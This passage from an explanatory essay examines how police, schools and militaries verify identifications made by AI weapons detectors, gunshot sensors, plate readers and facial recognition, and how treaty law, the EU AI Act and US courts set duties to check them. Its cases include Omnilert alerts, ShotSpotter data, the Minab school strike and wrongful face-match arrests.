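One remedy is to send alerts to fewer people. In Charles County, also in Maryland, they go only to the school district's security team, which reviews them before involving the police. The Inspector General recommended that Baltimore County reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages. In Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the boys' lawyers propose that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers be required to check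 an alert's status before sending anyone. That check would catch a cancelled alert forwarded as a screenshot, which a better app would not. It would also work whether the principal overrode the cancellation, as the lawsuit says, or missed it, as the Inspector General reported.

The responding officers might also have caught the error. According to the lawsuit, they had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes them studying it afterwards and deciding it looked more like a bag. By then they had searched Allen and found no gun, so it is hard to know how they would have interpreted the picture if they had looked at it in the car.

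*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the Inspector General's finding that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So of every 1,000 objects flagged, about 40 reached the district and fewer than one required a call to the police, which means a 90% score did not indicate a 90% chance that the police were needed. Some alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look, so the lawsuit goes too far in describing more than 99% of alerts as false positives.

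Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Its system did miss one in January 2025, when a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed another student and then himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports the company's explanation that he had not brandished the gun in view of the cameras running the software. A low threshold is sensible when the next step is for someone to look at the image, but it is much harder to defend when an unreviewed or cancelled alert can bring police with drawn guns.

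Allen's family suspects that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias in the software, which does not take race into account. That does not by itself show that the false alarm rate is the same for everyone, or that race had no effect on how the people who received the alert behaved. The court has not yet ruled on the lawsuit, which was filed in November 2026.

### How gunshot sensors work

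The Kenwood officials could see from the picture that the alert was wrong. With gunshot sensors, often nobody ever finds out.

ShotSpotter, the best-known American system, uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood. When software picks out a sudden bang, it works out the location partly from the difference in arrival times:

d₁ − d₂ = v × (t₁ − t₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the source to two sensors, t₁ and t₂ are the times at which the sound arrives, and v is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. If one sensor picks up the bang half a second after another, it is about 170 metres farther from the source. Many places fit that description, and on a map they form a curve. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the sound came from where the two cross.

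Agreement between gunshot sensors is good evidence of where a bang came from but much weaker evidence of what caused it, because a firework sets off all the nearby sensors just as a pistol does.

A reviewer employed by the company therefore listens to the recording and decides whether to classify it as gunfire. The reviewer can filter out some fireworks, but has only the sound to judge by. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's report *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the alert then appeared in an app that police analysts and some patrol officers could see. An analyst reported it to the city's emergency centre, and a dispatcher sent officers to search for victims, evidence and suspects.

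Reviewers can also change a classification, and what they already know about the case can influence them. In Rochester, New York, in 2016, a police officer shot and wounded Silvon Simmons and said that Simmons had fired first. ShotSpotter's software labelled the sounds as a helicopter. Company staff reclassified them as gunfire and counted three shots, then four, and found a fifth after the police asked them to look again. The officer had fired four times, so a fifth shot supported his account. A jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder. A judge later overturned his conviction for possessing a gun, finding the ShotSpotter evidence unreliable. Blind verification, which the FBI adopted for some fingerprints after the Mayfield case, is meant to prevent this kind of influence.

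### What happened after 50,000 alerts in Chicago

Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Company reviewers had classified all of them as probable gunshots, and the police had responded to each. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

EFF (2021), a digital rights group, concluded that the technology was ineffective at fighting gun crime and inaccurate. The Inspector General's figures give some support to the first claim but do not establish the second. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that missing evidence does not prove there was no shot, because the gunman may have picked up the shell casings, witnesses may have left or refused to talk, and officers may have arrived late or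 had little time to search.

That objection is sound, and a short calculation shows how much it matters. Let s be the share of alerts caused by real gunfire and e the chance that officers find evidence after real gunfire. If they never find evidence after a false alert, then

s × e = 9.1%

Nobody knows e, so the same result fits almost any level of accuracy.

| Chance of finding evidence after real gunfire | Share of alerts that were real gunfire |
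|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% |

The company puts its false positive rate at 0.5% over four years, citing an analysis by a firm called Edgeworth Analytics that relied on police customers to report errors. An officer who searches a dark street and finds nothing usually can't tell whether the noise was a firework or a shot, and so has no error to report. The analysis therefore counts these unexplained alerts as correct, which is no better justified than counting them all as false.

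A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller counted unconfirmed gunshot alerts separately from unfounded ones. In June 2023, the city's police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings and found 47 (5%) to be unfounded. The other 771 remained unconfirmed, so gunfire could have caused anywhere from 13% to 95% of the alerts.

Other research avoids this problem by measuring what changes after a city installs sensors. A 2020 study of St. Louis found about 30% fewer emergency calls reporting gunfire and 80% more police responses to it, but no significant fall in crime attributable to the sensors. A 2021 study of 68 large metropolitan counties found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. Eric Piza and colleagues later found that police in Kansas City, Missouri, collected more ballistic evidence in areas with sensors, though shootings did not fall. The extra evidence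 suggests that some alerts lead police to gunfire they would otherwise have missed, which can make a system useful even if many of its alerts are false. SoundThinking also says its alerts led Chicago's police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported by telephone.

Researchers can also make mistakes by treating alerts as confirmed events. A 2016 study reported that residents telephoned the police about only 12.4% of shooting incidents in Washington, DC. It used ShotSpotter data to count the incidents, so if some of those were fireworks, residents reported more than 12.4% of the real shootings.

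A city could learn more by firing blanks and setting off fireworks at known times and places, without telling the reviewers. This would show how often the system misses shots and how often it mistakes fireworks for them. To work out what share of alerts are correct, the city would also need to know how common gunfire and fireworks are in the neighbourhood.

Chicago's Inspector General found that ShotSpotter gunshot sensors had changed how some officers saw and treated people in areas with frequent alerts. A search of police records found 1,366 stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match a particular alert. In a sample of these, many officers gave the general number of alerts in the area, most of them unconfirmed, as a reason for the stop. Chicago switched the system off in September 2024.

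### Denise Green's number plate

A number plate is much easier to check than a sound, because an officer can read it. Plate readers photograph passing cars, convert the image into letters and digits, and look them up in a list of stolen or wanted vehicles.

Late on 30 March 2009, Denise Green was driving a burgundy Lexus saloon when a number plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The reader's photograph was too dark and blurred for the officers to make out the plate, and they were busy with another suspect. One of them radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle, a grey GMC truck.

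The dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was on the list, but had only the software's reading to work from and so could not tell whether it matched Green's plate. Sergeant Ja Han Kim, who had been listening to the radio, saw the Lexus and stopped behind it at a red light. He could have read the whole plate but did not, and assumed that the officers with the camera had already done so. He called for help. Officers pointed guns at Green, a 47-year-old bus driver with no criminal record, made her kneel and handcuffed her. They found the mistake when somebody checked her real plate number.

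In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit reversed a lower court's decision to rule for the city without a trial. It held that a jury could find the stop unreasonable because nobody had checked the plate. The city later settled for $495,000.

The division of work made the mistake more likely. The first officers had the alert but could not see the plate clearly, while Kim could see the plate but thought it had already been checked. If they had radioed "plate not visually confirmed", he would have known that it still needed checking.

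### Later misreads and the rules on checking

Newer cameras have made the same kind of error. In July 2023 police in Española, New Mexico, stopped Jaclynn Gonzales and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint after a Flock Safety camera read a 2 on her plate as a 7. In 2024 a misread digit led police in Toledo, Ohio, to stop Brandon Upchurch, and a police dog bit him during the stop.

Checking only the digits on a plate can miss a false match. In August 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, held Brittney Gilliam and four girls aged 6 to 17 at gunpoint and handcuffed some of them. Her plate number was on the list, but it belonged to a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The digits matched exactly, so only a check of the state or the vehicle type would have exposed the error. Aurora settled with the family for $1.9 million in 2024.

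Many police forces now require officers to read the plate themselves and confirm with a dispatcher that the vehicle is still wanted. Virginia put a similar rule into law in 2025, under which a plate reader alert alone is not grounds for a stop. The officer must either have an independent reason for suspicion or confirm that the plate or the vehicle's identifying characteristics match the record. Because matching the plate is enough, an officer in Gilliam's case could have matched the digits and still made the stop. Requiring the number, state and vehicle type to match would close this gap and take a few more seconds.

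None of those comparisons would reveal an out-of-date record. In November 2018 sheriff's deputies in California stopped Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, at gunpoint in a rental car. The plate reader had the right number and the right car. The car had been stolen earlier, but police had since recovered it and nobody had taken it off the list of stolen cars.

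## Legal duties to verify an identification

Virginia's law on number plates is unusual in specifying what an officer can compare before stopping a car. Most legal duties to verify an identification are vaguer. They require a commander or detective to check, but often do not specify whether checking means finding independent evidence or getting a colleague to agree.

### Verifying a military target

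Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds more than 170 states. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. If they learn that the target is not a military one, they must call off the attack or put it on hold.

Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a school, a home or a place of worship is helping the enemy's military action must presume that it is not. This presumption protects a school only if the attacker knows that the building is a school. Planners who read "naval facility" in a database may have no doubt, so in a case like Minab the duty to verify matters more than the presumption.

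The treaty defines neither "doubt" nor "feasible". When the United Kingdom ratified it in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The UK and several other states take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

Article 57 also doesn't specify how many sources a planner needs or whether they must be independent. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had wrongly located a Yugoslav arms agency there. They had checked several databases, but none showed that the embassy had moved to that site. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal recommended against investigating the bombing. It said that commanders must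 have an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets, but that a small number of failures doesn't prove a system inadequate if its precautions work in a very high percentage of cases. That standard is lenient toward a force that attacks many targets, since hitting ten wrong buildings out of 1,000 would still be a success rate of 99%.

### The US position

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It accepts that the customary law of war, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, requires feasible precautions to protect civilians, but it long rejected the presumption. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, first published in 2015, denied that customary law contained such a presumption. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians.

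The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. Its revised Law of War Manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. An analyst who knows nothing about a building must therefore treat it as civilian. But the manual sets no minimum probability and no age limit for the information, so a ten-year-old database entry could be enough to overcome the presumption, and only a further check would show if the entry was out of date.

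Iran has not ratified the protocol either, so Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relies on customary law, which it says also requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.

### The UN finding on Minab

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council, published its conclusions on the school strike on 17 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times quotes its finding that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The panel found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians, though a criminal court would need stronger proof.

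Failing to verify a target is not in itself a war crime. But a gross failure can be evidence that the attackers acted knowingly or recklessly, the legal researcher Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). The UN panel drew that conclusion, saying that the US attacked the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*).

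The same article reports that the panel found the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The officials who described the Pentagon's own investigation traced the strike to an old database entry and did not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true, but they require different checks. A recent satellite image could have shown the school's football pitch but not who was inside the building.

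The US government rejected the report. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that Iran's government was the only party to have committed war crimes, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said that the administration had left the Human Rights Council and did "not give credibility" to the findings. Neither statement addresses whether planners could have checked the building. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators had written to Washington three times and received no reply.

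The argument that more checking was not feasible therefore has to be built from officials' statements about the campaign. Planners had a long list of targets and little time to check it. The Belgrade committee's reasoning would also support the planners if nearly all their other targets were correct.

Human Rights Watch and Bo argue that the necessary checks were available. Bo adds that targeting software can flag old data and prompt a further check, and that failing to set it up to do so would itself breach the duty to verify. That point is uncertain because Maven may not have had such a function before the strike. The stronger argument is that the United States had time to check. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, it chose when the fighting would start, and even a quick comparison with recent images could have revealed the school. The finding that the United States breached its duty is well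 supported by the public evidence.

Recklessness is harder to establish, because it depends on what particular people knew. Commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings that much of the intelligence was old. Suppose 500 entries were old and each had a 1% chance of having become a civilian building. The chance that all 500 were still military would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, so a commander could be almost certain that the list contained a civilian building, even though each entry had a 99% chance of still being military. The law applies to each attack separately, which favours the commander, but the panel's position is supported by the fact that someone who skips a check for a whole list accepts the risk for the whole list.

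### Two people in the European Union

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face captured by a camera. The user may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The rule does not cover one-to-one checks of a claimed identity, such as those at a passport gate, and the act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The rule also does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A government could therefore exempt many of the searches most likely to lead to an arrest.

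Article 14(5) requires a second person's agreement but no independent evidence. Both reviewers may compare the same two faces, and one of them may be the system's operator. The article does not specify whether the second reviewer may know the first one's answer. In the Mayfield case, three FBI examiners agreed on the wrong man. In Robert Dillon's case, an analyst chose his photograph and the detective said he had compared it with the video himself, so the arrest might also have met the article's requirement if both reviewers had the required training.

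A separate provision, Article 26(10), forbids police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a search of recorded footage. It does not specify what else they need.

Article 14(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well it works.

### A match with nothing behind it

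The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids arrests without probable cause. It doesn't specify how many people or sources must support an identification, so courts decide that case by case.

Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes a case in which, according to the plaintiff, police had no evidence beyond a facial recognition match. On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's image through facial recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that both showed the man at the bank. In the images filed with the court, the two men had different head shapes, features and complexions, and little in common except being Black and having facial hair.

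Kilmer's sworn complaint said he had found the photograph "using investigative tools" and that the two men matched, but did not mention facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and took him to Kentucky, where he spent time in jail before his release on bail on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was at the bank.

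Osorio sued. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to end the case in Kilmer's favour, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He compared unquestioning trust in the software to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether a passer-by had robbed a bank. Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law, but the judge said any reasonable officer would have known that arresting someone on an uncorroborated AI conclusion was unlawful.

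The judge objected to trusting either the toy or the software without checking. The comparison does understate the software's value, since a face match, unlike a toy's answer, usually carries some information. The judge also distinguished an earlier case in which police had relied on an FBI file, saying that failing to check the FBI's work was materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result.

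At this stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's account was true. Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, could still win immunity once both sides have produced evidence. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling. Because Kilmer allegedly had no corroboration, the judge did not have to decide how much would have been enough.

### Whether a lineup counts

Porcha Woodruff lost a similar case in Detroit, where the police did have a second piece of evidence. In February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, they arrested her for a carjacking and held her for ten hours. A facial recognition search of petrol station video had led them to her photograph, and the victim then picked her from a lineup.

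Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's suit in August 2025. According to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, Levy called the arrest troubling but held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer was not immediately aware of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal.

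Levy's opinion acknowledges that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable", as quoted in the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). But the question was whether this officer had enough to justify the arrest, and courts usually treat a victim's identification as strong evidence. Statistically, though, the lineup was weak corroboration, because the search had already picked Woodruff for her resemblance to the woman in the video.

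The two rulings don't directly conflict. Osorio's case was at the pleading stage, whereas the officer in Woodruff's case had asked for summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence already gathered. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) opposed that request. Osorio also alleges that the detective misled the judge who issued the warrant. But together, the rulings mean that an officer who arrests on a match alone may have to pay damages, while one who first shows the victim a lineup may not, even if the lineup adds very little evidence.

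Detroit had already closed that gap for its own force. In June 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, the man wrongly arrested over stolen watches, agreeing to pay $300,000 and adopt new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match, or on a match followed by a lineup. They also need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a lineup. Woodruff was arrested more than a year before the settlement. Under the new rules, the victim's lineup choice could not have justified her arrest.

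### The Cleveland warrant

*State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), an Ohio appeal court opinion, concerns whether police had enough evidence to search a home. In February 2024, a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting Blake Story, who later died. The killer's face was too unclear for a facial recognition search. Six days later, detectives watching live cameras saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of the building the killer had run towards. They sent pictures of this man from a shop's camera to a regional intelligence centre, which searched for him with Clearview AI.

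The facial recognition search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). The centre called him a "likely match". The detective wrote in his search warrant application that police had "received an identification". He did not mention facial recognition, the other people in the photographs or the disclaimer that the results were only investigative leads. Police searched Tolbert's flat and found a gun and a black Adidas tracksuit.

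The case involved two identifications, based on different evidence. The first was that the man in the shop was Tolbert. The police had good corroboration for this, because records reportedly showed that Tolbert was on parole at the building they were already watching. A stranger picked by mistake would hardly ever have had that address. Tolbert's lawyers dispute part of this, saying that one police report did not list the flat as his parole address. The second identification was that the man in the shop was the killer. The software could not help with this one, which still rested on his build, hair, clothing and walk.

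In January 2025 the trial judge, Richard McMonagle, excluded the evidence from the search. He likened the match to an anonymous tip, which cannot establish probable cause alone, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. The appeal court reversed him in September because he had not made the findings that US law requires. He first had to decide whether the detective had knowingly or recklessly made a false statement. If so, he had to remove that statement and decide whether the rest of the application still justified the search.

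That second step is harder to decide than it looks. A search warrant requires a link between the crime and a place, not the suspect's name. Even without the match, the application described a man resembling the killer entering the building. But police got the flat's number from the parole record, which they found through the match.

The appeal court also told McMonagle to consider whether the detective had presented his own inference as a fact. Under Ohio's test, courts consider how directly the inference bears on the judge's decision and how complicated the reasoning behind it is. A face match used to name a suspect bears directly on that decision and rests on complicated reasoning, which favours Tolbert. The trial court excluded the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed a second time. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, filed its brief in that appeal in April 2026, and no decision appears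 to be public.

It is unclear who was responsible for verifying the facial recognition result. Cleveland's police told The Record that the intelligence centre, not the police, had decided to use facial recognition, but the centre's disclaimer leaves verification to investigators.

### Records, enforcement and compliance

The rules differ as much in what they require people to write down as in what they require them to check.

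| Rule | Independent evidence required? | Record required | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 57 | Not expressly; every feasible check | None specified | The attacker's own authorities, or an international court with jurisdiction |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | No; two people must agree | A log of the database, the matching image and the people who verified it | National regulators, who can fine companies |
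| Fourth Amendment, as applied to Osorio | Some corroboration; the kind is undecided | A sworn statement that does not mislead the judge | The person arrested, by suing |
| Detroit settlement | Yes; a lineup does not count | An audit of warrants based on face searches since 2017 | A federal court, for four years |
| Kentucky's model police policy | More than a match | A record of every face search | Mainly the police force itself |

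Enforcement is weakest in war. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, though Iran could accept its jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory. The US *Law of War Manual* gives victims no right to sue. The Pentagon's unpublished investigation is probably the best record of what planners checked in the Minab case.

Some evidence exists on how police officers follow the rules, and it is mostly discouraging. Kentucky law, as published by FindLaw, required a model policy by January 2024 explaining how face matches relate to probable cause. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's version requires police forces to keep records of all their searches. Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers a policy under which a match does not by itself establish probable cause, and Florence's police had a similar rule. Osorio's arrest came a year after the state's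 deadline.

In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger in September 2023 after a casino's facial recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer suspected that someone at the motor vehicle department was helping him. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer later testified that the arrest had needed corroboration and had none.

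Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a former guard at the casino swore that up to half of the alerts during his shifts were false, while its security director put the figure at about 10%. At either rate, the officer should have given more weight to a photograph on an official licence. The same article says that a detective who concluded that the arrest was wrongful was ordered not to write a report.

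People can enforce these rules only if they know that police used a face search. The ACLU's 2026 brief cites a *Washington Post* investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that authorities routinely did not tell defendants about the searches. Osorio and Tolbert could challenge the police because they found out that a face search had been used. No published study appears to show whether any of these rules has reduced wrongful arrests or mistaken strikes.

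### The cost of strict confirmation

One objection to requiring a second source is that a launcher may kill soldiers while their commander waits, or a violent suspect may escape while a detective waits. In the military case, the objection is strongest when an attack is under way. Article 57 allows for this because it requires only feasible checks, and a ship's crew with one minute can do far less than a planner with several weeks. The drawback of this flexibility is that a force can create its own emergency by preparing too many targets in too little time. The objection is therefore much weaker when the target is a fixed building and the attacker chose the date.

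A rule that a facial recognition match cannot by itself justify an arrest takes away little of the speed that police value in the technology, because officers can still use a match to decide whom to interview or watch. Robert Swanson, police chief in Middleburg Heights, a Cleveland suburb of about 15,000 people, says in News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* that work now takes minutes instead of weeks or months. His force recorded 1,377 searches in 2025, mostly for theft. He also says that a match is "not evidence" and only gives direction.

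Delaying Osorio's arrest would have done little harm. More than four months passed between the attempted fraud and his arrest, which left plenty of time to ask where he had been that day. A hasty arrest can also help the real culprit, because police have less reason to keep looking once they think they have solved the case.

Tolbert's case is harder for supporters of strict rules, because a jury in a murder trial may never hear about the gun if the evidence remains excluded. But the detective could have avoided that risk without waiting, by writing in the warrant application that a face search had returned several people and that one of them was on parole at the building the police were watching. A judge might well have granted a warrant on that basis.
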